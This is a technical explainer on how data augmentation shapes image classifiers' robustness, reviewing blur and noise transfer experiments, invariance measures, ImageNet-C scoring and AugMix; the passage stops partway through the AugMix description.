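# Why vision networks fail on image transformations they were not trained on

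## How augmentation teaches a network to ignore a change to an image

An image classifier is a program that takes a picture, stored as a grid of pixel values, and returns one label from a fixed list, such as "dog" or "teapot". Most modern classifiers are neural networks, which are long chains of simple arithmetic whose result depends on millions of adjustable numbers called weights. A common type, the convolutional network, slides small filters across the picture and records how strongly each patch matches each filter. These records are called features, and each later layer computes new features from the previous ones. Researchers test most ideas about classifiers on a few public collections of labelled pictures, mainly ImageNet, with about 1.2 million large colour photographs in 1,000 classes, and CIFAR-10, with 60,000 pictures of 32 by 32 pixels in 10 classes.

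Training means finding good weights. A loss function ℓ compares the network's output f(x) for an image x with the correct label y. It returns a small number for a confident right answer and a large one for a confident wrong answer. Over N training images the average loss is

L(f) = (1/N) Σᵢ ℓ(f(xᵢ), yᵢ),

and the training procedure changes the weights in many small steps, each in a direction that tends to lower this average.

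Researchers then measure accuracy on images not used in training. In an in-distribution test, these images come from the same source as the training images and are usually a random portion set aside beforehand. *Underspecification Presents Challenges for Credibility in Modern Machine Learning* (D'Amour, Heller and colleagues, 2020) treats a good score on such a test as a contract that covers only average performance on future images from that source. An out-of-distribution test uses images from a different source, or the same images after a transformation, which is any change that leaves the correct label the same. ImageNet-C, a widely used out-of-distribution test, applies 15 distortions, including noise, blur and simulated snow, to ImageNet's test images at five strengths each.

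Developers usually prepare a network for such changes by augmentation, which means adding altered copies of the training images to the training set with their original labels. Random crops and left-right flips are standard. Cropping an image and resizing it to the network's input size changes the object's position, apparent size and proportions together. Colour augmentation shifts hue, saturation, contrast or brightness. Yan and Huang (2020), in *Do CNNs Encode Data Augmentations?*, for example, multiplied saturation and contrast by a random factor between 0.5 and 1.5. Blur replaces each pixel with a weighted average of its neighbourhood. Averaging over a disc imitates an out-of-focus lens, and averaging along a line imitates movement. Uniform noise adds a separate random amount to every pixel, while salt-and-pepper noise turns randomly chosen pixels black or white. Rotation turns the image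 within its own plane.

In handcrafted augmentation, a person chooses these operations and their strengths in advance and must judge whether the label still applies after each change. In *The geometry of invariant learning*, Bouyahia, LeBlanc and Marchand (2026) note that a half turn makes a handwritten 6 into a 9, and that large shifts can push the object out of the frame.

### The augmented loss

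Augmentation changes the quantity that training minimises. Let t stand for a transformation and D for the distribution from which the developer draws transformations, for example "a blur of random width between 0 and 4 pixels". In the form that Hounie, Chamon and Ribeiro (2022), in *Automatic Data Augmentation via Invariance-Constrained Learning*, give it, the loss becomes

L_D(f) = (1/N) Σᵢ E[ℓ(f(t(xᵢ)), yᵢ)], with t drawn from D.

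The symbol E stands for the average over all draws of t. For most families of transformations, nobody can compute that average exactly, because there are infinitely many angles or blur widths. Instead, each time an image comes up in training, the program draws one transformation at random, applies it and updates the network on the result. Over many passes through the data, the average over these samples approximates the full average.

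The formula rewards the correct label on every altered copy that D can produce. It contains no term at all for a transformation that D never produces. Take rotation, with angles drawn evenly between 30 degrees to the left and 30 degrees to the right. Writing R(θ) for a turn by θ degrees, the loss is

L₃₀(f) = (1/N) Σᵢ (1/60) ∫ ℓ(f(R(θ)xᵢ), yᵢ) dθ, with θ running from −30 to 30.

Two networks can give identical outputs on every training image turned by up to 30 degrees, yet differ on the same images turned by 90 degrees, where one labels them correctly and the other labels them all "teapot". Their losses on L₃₀ are equal, so further training on L₃₀ gives no reason to prefer one network over the other.

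That describes only what the loss permits. The loss alone does not determine what a trained network does at 90 degrees, because the weights that handle a 25-degree turn also help handle a 45-degree one. The network's design, starting weights and training procedure all influence the outcome, as do the photographs, which may already show objects at odd angles. Experiments are needed to find out whether the learned behaviour extends past the training range.

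One such experiment shows how much of a network's behavior the training loss leaves undetermined. D'Amour and colleagues trained 50 copies of ResNet-50, a standard convolutional network, on ImageNet. The copies differed only in the random seed, which sets the starting weights and the order of the images. On ordinary test images, their average accuracy was 75.9%, with a standard deviation of about 0.1 percentage points. On heavily pixelated images, the standard deviation was 2.4 points, more than twenty times as large, and a copy's accuracy on ordinary images did little to predict its accuracy on the distorted ones. But the average accuracy on the pixelated images was 19.7%, a fall of about 56 points, which is far larger than the differences among the copies. Networks of one design, trained in one way, therefore vary much less than the loss allows. Comparisons between different models suggest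 the same. *Accuracy on the Line* (2021) reports that, for several kinds of shift, out-of-distribution accuracy rises with in-distribution accuracy in a nearly straight line, though it also reports clear exceptions.

### Invariance and equivariance

The property that augmentation aims at has a precise definition. The orbit of an image is the set of all versions of it that a family of transformations produces, for example all its rotations. A classifier f is invariant to the family if

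f(t(x)) = f(x) for every image x and every t in the family,

which means that its output is constant along each orbit.

Equivariance is a weaker demand, and mostly concerns the features inside the network. Let E(x) now stand for the features that a network computes from x. Wang (2026), in *Exact equivariance, kept through training, buys zero-shot generalisation across the symmetry group*, writes the condition as

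E(t(x)) = ρ(t)E(x),

where ρ(t) is a fixed operation on the features that corresponds to t. If the picture moves ten pixels to the right and the map of filter responses moves ten pixels to the right as well, the features are equivariant to that shift. Nothing about the object's position is lost; it changes in a way that later layers can predict. Invariance is the special case in which ρ(t) does nothing. An equivariant map can also yield an invariant answer: the sum of the filter responses over all positions stays the same wherever the object sits.

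A network can classify altered images correctly without invariant features. *Is Robustness To Transformations Driven by Invariant Neural Representations?* (Zaidi, Boix and colleagues, 2020) mentions one way this could happen, in which some parts of a network specialise in blurred images and others in sharp ones. In *Learning robust visual representations using data augmentation invariance*, Hernández-García, König and Kietzmann (2019) measured invariance at each layer of a nine-layer convolutional network, which they trained on CIFAR-10 with random shifts, rotations, stretches and changes of contrast and brightness. They divided the distance an image's features moved when they altered the image by the average distance between the features of different images, then subtracted the result from one. This score is 1 when the features do not move, and 0 when an altered copy lies as far from its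 original as an unrelated image does on average.

The network classified 91.5% of test images correctly, yet its features were no more invariant in the deeper layers than the raw pixels were. When the researchers added a term to the loss that rewarded similar features for copies of the same image, invariance rose with depth in every layer but the last, and accuracy was 92.2%. Ordinary augmentation has no such term and rewards the network only for labeling each copy correctly.

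Yan and Huang tested whether a trained network's features reveal how an image was augmented. A linear ranking model on the features of a ResNet-18, a smaller relative of ResNet-50, picked the more tightly zoomed of two copies of an image in 90% of new pairs, against 50% for guessing. It ranked pairs by contrast correctly every time. The early layers carried most of this information, and it faded towards the output. So a network trained on augmented images still encodes the change in its features, but learns to give the same label despite it.

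### Full and partial invariance

Invariance, as defined above, must hold for every image x, but the augmented loss averages over N training images. *Why do deep convolutional networks generalize so poorly to small image transformations?* (Azulay and Weiss, 2018) uses this difference to distinguish full from partial invariance. A fully invariant system gives the same output for any pattern and its shifted version. The paper's example is a classifier that uses only an image's power spectrum, which measures the strength of coarse and fine variations regardless of where they lie, and so doesn't change when the image shifts. A partially invariant system gives the same output only when the pattern was in the training set or resembles something in it.

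Azulay and Weiss illustrate partial invariance with a support vector machine, an older type of classifier that compares a new image with selected training examples. Adding shifted copies of every training image makes the machine, by construction, accept shifts of those images, but nothing keeps its answer steady when a pattern unlike any of them is shifted. They argue that convolutional networks trained with random crops are much closer to this machine than most people assume, since moving an image by one pixel could change a network's answer in as many as 30% of cases. They point out that a rule that is invariant only on the training images can reduce the training error to zero, and the loss contains no incentive to learn a more general invariance.

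Training with rotations of up to 30 degrees does not require a network to ignore those rotations in every possible image, including one already lying on its side. A network that did so would ignore all rotations, because two 30-degree turns make a 60-degree turn and six make a half turn, and it could not tell a 6 from a 9. The augmented copies all start from the original photographs, so the loss has a term for an upright cat turned by 20 degrees but none for a cat already at 30 degrees turned by another 20.

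Rotations through the full circle form a group, because any two in a row make another rotation in the set and each has an inverse. Rotations within 30 degrees do not form a group, because two in a row can exceed 30 degrees. *Deep invariant networks with differentiable augmentation layers* (2022) proves that averaging a model's outputs over many transformed copies of the input makes the averaged model exactly invariant if the transformations form a group, and only approximately invariant otherwise.

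### Three things that "memorising" can mean

In *AugMix*, Hendrycks, Mu and colleagues (2019) introduced a method of mixing many augmentations and named "the memorization of fixed augmentations" as a common way networks fail on distorted images. The phrase is still used, and it covers quite different kinds of failure.

A network trained on one kind of transformation, such as salt-and-pepper noise, may still fail on another, such as uniform noise or blur. Adding the missing kind to the training set fixes that one failure, but the number of possible distortions is unlimited.

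A network may fail on a different strength or range of the same kind of change, such as a wider blur than any in training, or a 60-degree rotation after training on 30-degree ones. The developer can often widen the training range, at least until the label no longer fits the changed image. Whether a change counts as a new strength or a new kind is partly a matter of convention. For example, blurring along a horizontal line and blurring over a disc are both called blurs, though they average pixels over different shapes.

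A network may also fail when a transformation it was trained on is applied to other objects. Suppose the training set contains blurred dogs and sharp dogs, but only sharp chairs. Zaidi and colleagues call success on blurred dogs within-category robustness and success on blurred chairs across-category robustness. Across-category robustness matters in practice for collections in which a few classes have many images and most have few, the situation that *Do Deep Networks Transfer Invariances Across Classes?* (2022) examines. A developer can easily blur every chair, but no simple operation gives every chair a new background, so for changes like that the network would have to carry over what it learned from the larger classes.

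The augmented loss pairs a transformation t with an image x. The first two failures involve a t that D never produced, and the last involves a familiar t in a new pairing. Evidence about one of these failures is not enough to predict the others. For example, a network trained on blurred dogs could handle blurred chairs but still fail on noisy images.

### Train on one transformation, test on another

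In most experiments on these questions, researchers train a network on some transformations and test it on others that they held out of training. Accuracy on the held-out transformations means little by itself, so they compare it with several other accuracy figures.

Chance is the accuracy of blind guessing, which is one divided by the number of classes if all are equally common. Geirhos, Medina Temme and colleagues (2018), in *Generalisation in humans and deep neural networks*, used 16 broad classes, so chance was 6.25%. An untreated network has the same design as the augmented one but has trained only on ordinary images. If it matches the augmented network on the held-out transformation, the augmentation contributed nothing, and if it does better, the augmentation did harm. A specialist has trained on the test transformation itself. Its score shows how much usable information remains in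 the altered images for that design to extract. Without that score, nobody could tell whether a network had failed to generalise or the images were too damaged for it to recognise. Geirhos and colleagues also tested people, whose results show that one visual system can cope with many distortions.

In the experiment by Geirhos and colleagues, networks trained on every distortion except one kind of noise scored 11 to 14% on that noise, about a tenth of the way from chance to the score of a specialist trained on it, which was more than 70%. *Examining the Impact of Blur on Recognition by Convolutional Networks* (Vasiljevic, Chakrabarti and Shakhnarovich, 2016) found partial transfer between some types of blur, which a report that gives only "success" or "failure" would hide.

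Comparisons between networks need equal training time, because longer training may improve a network on everything. Scores from different experiments are often not comparable, because some experiments count an answer as right only if the network's top choice is correct, while others accept the correct label anywhere in its top five. A network may also switch from one wrong label to another after a tiny shift, which accuracy does not measure. Azulay and Weiss therefore counted how often the top answer changed.

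It is also hard to keep a transformation out of training, because the training photographs may already contain it. Hendrycks and colleagues removed contrast, colour, brightness and sharpness operations from their augmentation, and used no noise or blur, to avoid overlap with ImageNet-C. This did not change the photographs themselves, and ImageNet shows objects in many lights, sizes and orientations. Zaidi and colleagues tested only four of their twelve transformations on ImageNet, because some of the others were already present in its images and could not be removed.

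## Training on one distortion and testing on others

Hendrycks and colleagues wrote that networks memorise the distortions in their training set, citing two earlier experiments. In 2016, Vasiljevic and colleagues trained networks on some kinds of blur, tested them on others, and found a good deal of transfer. In 2018, Geirhos and colleagues ran a similar test with noise and several other distortions and found almost no transfer.

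### Blur

Vasiljevic and colleagues began with VGG-16, a convolutional network with 16 layers of weights, already trained on ImageNet's mostly sharp photographs. They resized each test photograph so that its shorter side measured 384 pixels, then blurred it by averaging nearby pixels. They averaged over discs with a radius of 2, 4, 6 or 8 pixels to simulate defocus, and along horizontal or vertical lines 4 or 8 pixels long to simulate steady motion. For camera shake, they averaged along random curved paths inside a 17-by-17-pixel square. Accuracy here means top-five accuracy.

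The network correctly classified 90.88% of sharp photographs, 83.32% of those with an 8-pixel horizontal blur and 60.97% of those blurred with the largest disc. Enlarging the blurred photographs lowered accuracy further, because it enlarged the blur too. At twice the size, accuracy on the largest disc blur was 22.52%.

Blur might have destroyed the detail that separates one class from another, the network's design might have been unable to use what was left, or the network might have had too few blurred examples to learn from. To find out, the researchers fine-tuned the network, continuing its training from its existing weights, for three epochs, or passes through the training set, on each of five different mixes of images. For the camera-shake mix, they left 20% of the images sharp and blurred the rest along 10,000 random paths, none of which they used in the test. The table gives each network's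 top-five accuracy in percent. The radii are those of the defocus discs.

| Test images | No fine-tuning | Sharp + radius 4 | Sharp + radii 2, 4, 6, 8 | Sharp + radius 8 | Radius 8 only | Sharp + camera shake |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sharp | 90.88 | 91.36 | 90.59 | 91.03 | 16.10 | 90.56 |
| Defocus, radius 4 | 81.48 | 89.84 | 89.44 | 85.39 | 67.03 | 87.79 |
| Defocus, radius 8 | 60.97 | 66.90 | 87.01 | 87.88 | 88.43 | 82.36 |
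| Camera shake | 69.02 | 73.18 | 80.78 | 79.60 | 60.52 | 88.84 |
| Horizontal motion, 8 pixels | 83.32 | 81.09 | 80.66 | 80.62 | 28.02 | 88.52 |

Fine-tuning on all four disc sizes raised accuracy on the strongest defocus from 60.97% to 87.01% and lowered accuracy on sharp images by only 0.3 points. The blurred photographs therefore still contained most of the information, and VGG-16 could use it after a little training. Deblurring the photographs first worked no better, even with a program that was given the exact blur and took about four minutes per image. On a subset of the images, the original network scored 87.00% after deblurring, and the fine-tuned network scored 87.15% without it.

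Fine-tuning recovered less of the lost accuracy in semantic segmentation, where a network assigns a class to every pixel. On the strongest defocus, the standard measure of overlap with the correct regions rose from 23.1% to 43.0%, compared with 70.0% for the original network on sharp images. Vasiljevic and colleagues suggest that blur harms segmentation more because it smears the boundaries between objects.

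The columns of the table also show how far training on one blur helps with another. A simple measure is the share of the possible gain that carries over:

share = (a_other − a_none) / (a_same − a_none)

Here a_none is the accuracy without fine-tuning, a_same the accuracy after fine-tuning on sharp images and the test blur, and a_other the accuracy after fine-tuning on sharp images and a different blur. A share of 0 means no transfer and 1 means complete transfer. Training on radius 4 recovered 22% of the possible gain on radius 8, and training on radius 8 recovered 47% of the gain on radius 4. Training on camera shake recovered 79% of the gain on radius 8, and training on the four disc sizes recovered 59% of the gain on camera shake.

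So networks generalized less well from weak to strong blur of the same kind than from camera shake to defocus. This may be because the camera-shake set was more varied, with 10,000 paths, while the defocus sets had at most four discs. The strength of the training blur also mattered. On camera shake, a network trained on defocus discs of radius 8 scored 79.60%, nearly as much as one trained on all four sizes, while a network trained on radius 4 scored only 73.18%.

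Horizontal motion blur was the exception. Training on any of the three mixes of sharp and defocused images lowered accuracy on it from 83.32% to about 81%, while training on camera shake raised accuracy to 88.52%. Vasiljevic and colleagues attribute this to the direction of the blur. Averaging along a horizontal line blurs vertical edges but leaves horizontal edges sharp, whereas averaging over a disc blurs edges in every direction. Horizontal motion blur therefore combines sharp and blurred edges in a way that neither sharp nor defocused photographs do.

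They offered this as a likely reason but did not test it, as they could have by training on vertical motion and testing on horizontal. The drop is also small, and part of it might come from the extra training, since the table has no control network trained for three more epochs on sharp images alone. The rise after camera-shake training is about twice as large and harder to attribute to the extra training.

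The network trained only on the strongest defocus specialised the most. It scored highest on that blur, at 88.43%, but its accuracy on sharp photographs fell from above 90% to 16.10% in three epochs. Mixing in sharp images almost entirely prevented this drop and lowered accuracy on blurred images by only half a point. Jang, McCormack and Tong (2021), in *Noise-trained deep neural networks effectively predict human vision and its neural responses*, found the same pattern with noise. Training a similar network, VGG-19, at a single noise level improved its accuracy on noisy images and reduced it on clean ones, and mixing clean and noisy images removed most of the harm. A network that fails outside its training distortion may therefore have lost an ability it had earlier. A developer can prevent that loss by including undistorted images in training, but failure on a blur that was never in the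 training set is a different problem.

Vasiljevic and colleagues also examined how blur affects the features at different depths of VGG-16. The network has five pooling layers, which shrink the map of features by summarising small neighbourhoods. At every position in each of these layers, the researchers compared which features were active (nonzero) for a sharp photograph and for its copy with radius-8 defocus, and counted the mismatches. In the original network, the two patterns differed at all five layers. In the network fine-tuned on blur with four disc sizes, they still differed in the early layers but became similar at the fourth and especially the fifth. The researchers suggest that each early feature covers too small an area of the image to separate blur from content, or that invariance to blur is easier to achieve once the features describe objects.

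This is some evidence that the network learned real invariance to blur, unlike the CIFAR-10 network of Hernández-García and colleagues, whose deep features were no more invariant than the raw pixels. But the evidence comes from an example photograph and a blur in the training mix, so it does not show whether the deep features also stay the same under a blur that the network never trained on.

### Noise

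Geirhos and colleagues compared networks with people. In each trial, a volunteer saw a picture for 200 milliseconds, then a patterned mask that limits further processing in the brain, and had 1.5 seconds to click on one of the 16 classes, such as dog, car or chair. The researchers ran twelve experiments, each of which altered the pictures in a different way. Most experiments had five or six volunteers, and together they produced 82,880 trials.

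The researchers first tested three networks trained on ordinary ImageNet photographs. They did about as well as people on greyscale pictures and pictures with inverted colours. People did better on the other distortions, by a small margin for low contrast and a larger one for blur and uniform noise. Under strong uniform noise, one of the networks, ResNet-152, classified almost every picture as a bottle.

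They then trained new networks from scratch to see whether augmentation would close the gap. All used the ResNet-50 architecture with 16 outputs. Nine networks each trained for 100 epochs on one version of the images: ordinary colour, greyscale, low contrast, blur, a filter that keeps only fine detail, phase noise (which shifts the wave patterns that make up an image out of line), quarter-turn rotations, salt-and-pepper noise or uniform noise. During training, they drew the strength of the distortion at random from the levels used in the tests.

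Each of these specialist networks beat the volunteers by a large margin on the distortion it was trained on. The volunteers had only about ten minutes of practice before each experiment, so the comparison is not a fair test of learning ability. The results do show that the distorted pictures contained enough information for the task and that an ordinary network and training procedure could extract it. Vasiljevic and colleagues found the same for blur.

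On other distortions, the specialists did slightly better than the network trained on ordinary colour pictures in a few cases, and worse in others. Most starkly, a network trained on salt-and-pepper noise scored close to chance on uniform noise, and vice versa. The researchers had turned the pictures grey and reduced their contrast to 30% before adding either noise, so only the type of noise was new to each network.

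Geirhos and colleagues report that people find uniform and salt-and-pepper noise much alike, but they based this on informal comparisons and ran no trials with salt-and-pepper noise. They did test uniform noise, and volunteers still classified about 75% of pictures correctly when it shifted each pixel by up to a tenth of the range from black to white. The volunteers had never seen many of the exact distortions tested outside the laboratory, so the researchers took their scores as proof that a visual system can generalise to new distortions.

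Geirhos and colleagues tested whether training on more than one distortion helps networks handle new ones. They trained some networks on uniform noise together with one other distortion, and two more on everything except one kind of noise. These last two reached high accuracy on all eight versions of the pictures in their training set, so a single network could learn many distortions at once. But they scored only 11 to 14% on the withheld noise. Almost nothing they had learned carried over, even though their training set included a closely related noise.

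The networks trained on two distortions also trained for longer than those trained on one, which the researchers acknowledge makes the comparison between them unfair. The networks trained on pairs did better than the specialists on a few distortions that neither had trained on, but they had trained for 200 epochs and the specialists for 100. A network trained on uniform noise alone also did better after 200 epochs than one trained for 100. Longer training may therefore explain most of the gain that seemed to come from adding a second distortion. Too little training does not explain why the networks trained on all but one noise failed, because they also trained for 200 epochs.

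How far this failure generalises is less certain. In the all-but-one test, the researchers tried withholding only two distortions, uniform noise and salt-and-pepper noise. Uniform noise was among the hardest distortions for every network, and an easier one such as low contrast might have given a different result. The noise was also very strong. After the contrast reduction, the picture filled 30% of the range from black to white, while the strongest uniform noise could raise or lower a pixel's value by 90% of the full range. At that level, 44.4% of the pixels went beyond black or white and were clipped to those limits.

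Rusak, Schott and colleagues (2020) point to this difference in strength in *A simple way to make neural networks robust against diverse image corruptions*. In their own experiments, carefully tuned training on Gaussian noise, which adds a random amount from a bell curve to each pixel, raised accuracy on a coloured form of salt-and-pepper noise from 24% to 57%.

When Geirhos and colleagues submitted their paper to the NeurIPS conference, one reviewer called the overall conclusions "unsurprising", since one should expect networks to do poorly on data they have not trained on. The same reviewer was more surprised that ordinary networks did so well on greyscale pictures, and asked why networks generalise to some distortions and not others. The experiment could not show why, because it measured which pairs of distortions transferred but did not vary any property of the distortions, such as how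 coarse the noise was, that might predict the result.

### From blur to noise and back

Blur removes fine detail from an image and noise adds it, so training on one gives a network little practice with the other. Dodge and Karam (2017), in *Quality Resilient Deep Neural Networks*, chose this pair for that reason. Using four small collections of photographs, they fine-tuned VGG-16 on either Gaussian noise or Gaussian blur (a weighted average that favours the nearest pixels), leaving half of each training batch clean. They tested each network at ten strengths of each distortion and averaged its accuracy over them, so a score of 1 means no errors at any strength. The table shows their results for 50 ImageNet classes.

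| Network | Score on noise | Score on blur |
|---|---|---|
| Trained on clean images | 0.52 | 0.28 |
| Trained on clean and noisy images | 0.77 | 0.30 |
| Trained on clean and blurred images | 0.49 | 0.67 |
| Trained on clean, noisy and blurred images | 0.77 | 0.63 |
| Mixture of specialists | 0.78 | 0.68 |

Training on noise raised the noise score by 0.25 and the blur score by 0.02. Training on blur raised the blur score by 0.39 and lowered the noise score by 0.03. The other three collections gave similar results. Across all four, training raised the score on the distortion used in training by 0.20 to 0.39 and changed the score on the other distortion by −0.03 to +0.05.

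Dodge and Karam's remedy was the mixture in the last row. It combines the clean, noise and blur networks, and a fourth, much smaller network sets how much weight each of the three answers gets for each image. This gating network has about 98,500 parameters, against 135 million in each of the other three. The best weights were nearly equal for lightly distorted images and favoured the network trained on the matching distortion for heavily distorted ones. The mixture did a little better than a single network trained on both distortions, but it was about three times the size.

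Much of that extra size was unnecessary. When the specialists kept separate early layers and shared the later ones, the combined system needed about 40% of the weights and performed at least as well. Sharing the early layers and separating only the last few worked much worse. Adapting to a distortion therefore mostly requires changes near the input. Vasiljevic and colleagues' measurements are consistent with this, since sharp and blurred copies of an image produced different features in early layers but matching ones in later layers. If early layers compensate for the distortion, later layers can process all images the same way.

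A mixture of this kind does not need a label for an image's distortion, but its developer must have trained a specialist for that distortion. Hendrycks and Dietterich (2019) observe in *Benchmarking Neural Network Robustness to Common Corruptions and Perturbations* that the method assumes the distortions are known beforehand. It handles known distortions well but offers no obvious help with a new one.

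All of these experiments used convolutional networks. Gao, Agarwal and colleagues (2026), in *A Mechanistic Analysis of Adversarial Fine-tuning of Vision Transformers*, repeated the blur-and-noise test on ViT-B/16, a vision transformer trained on millions of ImageNet pictures. Vision transformers are a newer design that divides a picture into patches and computes its features by comparing every patch with every other. The researchers fine-tuned six copies of the model, one for each of three strengths of Gaussian blur and three of Gaussian noise. This was ordinary augmentation with random noise or blur, despite the word "adversarial" in the title. Each copy was fine-tuned on 10,000 distorted images and tested on 1,000 new ones.

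On the strongest blur, the original model's first choice was correct on 64.9% of images. The copy trained on the mildest blur reached 72.5%, nearly three-quarters of the gain made by the copy trained on the strongest blur, which reached 75.3%. Vasiljevic and colleagues had found much less transfer from mild to strong blur, with a different network and larger accuracy gaps. Gao and colleagues found that training on either blur or noise improved accuracy on the other little or not at all, and did not reduce it. Accuracy on clean images also stayed about the same. With 1,000 test images, an accuracy near 65% has a standard error of about 1.5 points, so the test could have missed only a small amount of transfer.

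Gao and colleagues also trained a sparse autoencoder on the transformer's second-to-last block. This is a second network that re-expresses a layer's features as a small number of active components. The components for a clean image and its blurred copy were about as similar in the original model as in the fine-tuned one. Fine-tuning had made the model more accurate on blurred images without making these late features noticeably more invariant to blur. Vasiljevic and colleagues saw a different result in VGG-16, but the two teams measured similarity differently, and Gao and colleagues fine-tuned on far fewer images.

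### Whether the networks memorised their distortions

Hendrycks and colleagues proposed AugMix partly to prevent memorisation. In their introduction, they cite both founding experiments for the claim that training on distortions "only encourages networks to memorize" those distortions and leaves the networks unable to generalise to new ones. A page later, they write more cautiously that blur training "can fail to generalize to unseen blurs" or to blurs with other settings.

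Vasiljevic and colleagues had described their own result more favourably, as "a fair amount of generalization between different degrees and types of blur". But the caption to their main table also gives some support to the harsher reading. There they note that training on either defocus or camera shake helped with the other, then write that the drop on horizontal motion after defocus training suggests no generalisation across types of blur.

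The results fit the cautious version of the claim. Networks trained on defocus failed on horizontal motion blur, and training on moderate defocus achieved only about a fifth of the possible gain on strong defocus. But training on camera shake improved performance on strong defocus by 21 points, so the network could generalise to at least one new kind of blur.

Hendrycks and Dietterich gave a milder account earlier in 2019, when they introduced ImageNet-C. They wrote that fine-tuning on one type of blur is not enough for a network to generalise to other blurs, and that fine-tuning on several can slightly lower performance. Both statements agree with the table if "not enough" allows for partial transfer. They cited this earlier research when they discouraged others from training on ImageNet-C's distortions, so the interpretation of these experiments also influenced how researchers later measured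 robustness.

In the noise experiment, scores on the withheld noise were so close to chance that "unable to generalize" is a fair summary. But that experiment covered only two very strong noises, and Geirhos and colleagues reported that, among other distortions, training on one sometimes slightly improved performance on another.

The word "memorise" overstates what either experiment showed, and neither Vasiljevic and colleagues nor Geirhos and colleagues used it for what their networks had learned about distortions. In the noise experiment, the program drew new random noise for each training picture, and the researchers tested the networks on pictures outside the training set. A specialist that scores above 70% under those conditions cannot have stored particular noise patterns. It has learned to recognise objects through any sample of one kind of noise, which is a narrow form of generalisation.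 Similarly, the camera-shake network succeeded on random paths that were not among its 10,000 training paths.

The results for blur and noise in Dodge and Karam's experiment, and in that of Gao and colleagues, come close to memorisation, in the sense that a network learns to cope with one kind of distortion and gains nothing on other kinds. But training on blur can also help with noise. *Improved modeling of human vision by incorporating robustness to blur* (2024) reports that training convolutional networks on blur significantly raised their accuracy on 14 of 19 distortions from ImageNet-C and its supplementary set. The networks trained on strong blur improved on defocus, motion and other blurs, and also became far more robust to all four kinds of pixel noise, none of which resembles a blur.

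## Training on noise or on many mixed operations

Up to 2018, each experiment on blur and noise used its own distortions, strengths and pictures, which made remedies hard to compare. Hendrycks and Dietterich published ImageNet-C in 2019 as a common test. Most later papers on handcrafted augmentation meant to help networks handle distortions absent from the training set report results on ImageNet-C, or on CIFAR-10-C and CIFAR-100-C, which apply the same distortions to small pictures in 10 and 100 classes. One such method tuned a single kind of noise, and another, AugMix, mixed many mild operations.

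### ImageNet-C and the mean corruption error

ImageNet-C contains 15 distortions. Three are pixel noise: Gaussian noise, shot noise (which imitates the random arrival of light) and impulse noise (the coloured form of salt-and-pepper noise). The others are four blurs (defocus, frosted glass, motion and zoom), four weather effects (snow, frost, fog and changed brightness) and four digital effects (changed contrast, elastic stretching, pixelation and JPEG compression). Each distortion comes in five strengths, so every test image has 75 altered copies. Hendrycks and Dietterich allow researchers to train on crops, flips and other distortions such as uniform noise, and ask anyone who trains on the 15 to report it. They supply four extra distortions, including speckle noise and spattered mud, for tuning a method beforehand.

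Some distortions hide the object more than others, so a plain average of error rates would mostly reflect the hardest ones. Hendrycks and Dietterich therefore divide a network's errors on each distortion c by those of AlexNet, an early convolutional network:

CE_c = (Σₛ E_{s,c}) / (Σₛ E_{s,c}^AlexNet), with the strength s running from 1 to 5.

Here E_{s,c} is the share of images the network gets wrong under distortion c at strength s. The mean corruption error, or mCE, is the average of the 15 values, usually multiplied by 100. In fog, for example, Rusak and colleagues measured an average error of 81.9% for AlexNet and 54.2% for ResNet-50, so ResNet-50's score for fog is 66. ResNet-50's mCE over all 15 distortions is 76.7, so it makes roughly three-quarters as many errors as AlexNet.

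Much of that improvement comes from better recognition in general, as ResNet-50 also makes far fewer errors on clean images (23.9%, against 43.5% for AlexNet). Hendrycks and Dietterich also computed a relative version of the measure, which subtracts each network's clean error first. ResNet-50 scores 105 on that version, slightly worse than AlexNet. A network can therefore have a lower mCE without being less sensitive to distortion.

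### Gaussian noise at a well-chosen strength

Rusak and colleagues fine-tuned an ImageNet-trained ResNet-50, adding Gaussian noise to half the images in each batch. They tuned the noise's standard deviation, σ, and found that the best value was about 0.5 on a scale where black is 0 and white is 1. Accuracy on ImageNet-C rose from 39.2% to 49.4%, while accuracy on clean images fell only slightly, from 76.1% to 75.9%.

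Part of that gain is expected, since Gaussian noise is one of the 15 distortions and two others are similar types of noise. But accuracy on the other 12, which are blurs, weather and digital effects, also rose from 42.3% to 47.1%, even though fine-tuning included none of them.

The strength of the training noise mattered more for generalizing to other distortions than a close match to the test noise did. Rusak and colleagues also trained a network on the five strengths of Gaussian noise that ImageNet-C uses, from 0.08 to 0.38. It reached 67% on the test's Gaussian noise, against 58% for the network trained at 0.5, but it did worse than that network on the 12 other distortions, at 45.2%.

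Rusak and colleagues attribute the contrary result of Geirhos and colleagues to much stronger noise. The strongest uniform noise in the 2018 experiment had a standard deviation of 0.9/√3, or about 0.52, which is almost the same as the best setting Rusak and colleagues found. It was more than three times as strong only relative to the contrast of the images, which was low in the 2018 experiment. Geirhos and colleagues also tested with noise this strong, whereas the noise in ImageNet-C has a standard deviation of at most 0.38. The explanation is plausible but untested, because Rusak and colleagues did not rerun the 2018 experiment with weaker noise.

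The training procedure also mattered. Rusak and colleagues cite an experiment in which Ford and colleagues (2019) trained a different network, InceptionV3, from scratch, adding noise to every image with σ drawn at random between 0 and 0.4. Accuracy on ImageNet-C rose by 3.9 points. Rusak and colleagues gained 7.9 points with the same architecture by fine-tuning it with σ fixed at 0.4 and leaving half of each batch clean. They also trained a ResNet-50 on noise from scratch, which worked less well than fine-tuning.

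They then trained a small second network to produce whatever pixel noise most disrupted the classifier, while training the classifier to resist it. The amount of Gaussian noise needed to make the classifier mislabel a typical image rose to 137 units, from 39 before any noise training and 75 after ordinary noise training. However, accuracy on the 12 other distortions rose only from 47.1% to 47.7%. Noise training had already produced most of its benefit for blur, weather and digital effects by the time the classifier reached a moderate level of noise tolerance.

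### AugMix, step by step

AugMix, by Hendrycks and colleagues, creates variety by averaging the images produced by several short sequences of operations, because applying one operation after another soon ruins a picture.

For each training image, the program builds three chains. In each chain it draws one, two or three operations at random, such as a rotation, a sideways shift or posterising (which cuts the number of brightness levels), and applies them in turn at random strengths. It averages the three results with random weights w₁, w₂ and w₃ from a Dirichlet distribution, which yields non-negative numbers that sum to 1. Finally, it blends this average with the original image x, using a number m between 0 and 1 from a Beta distribution:

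x_mix = m·x + (1 − m)·(w₁c₁(x) + w₂c₂(x) + w₃c₃(x)),

where c₁, c₂ and c₃ are the chains. With the default settings, every combination of weights is equally likely, and so is every value of m.

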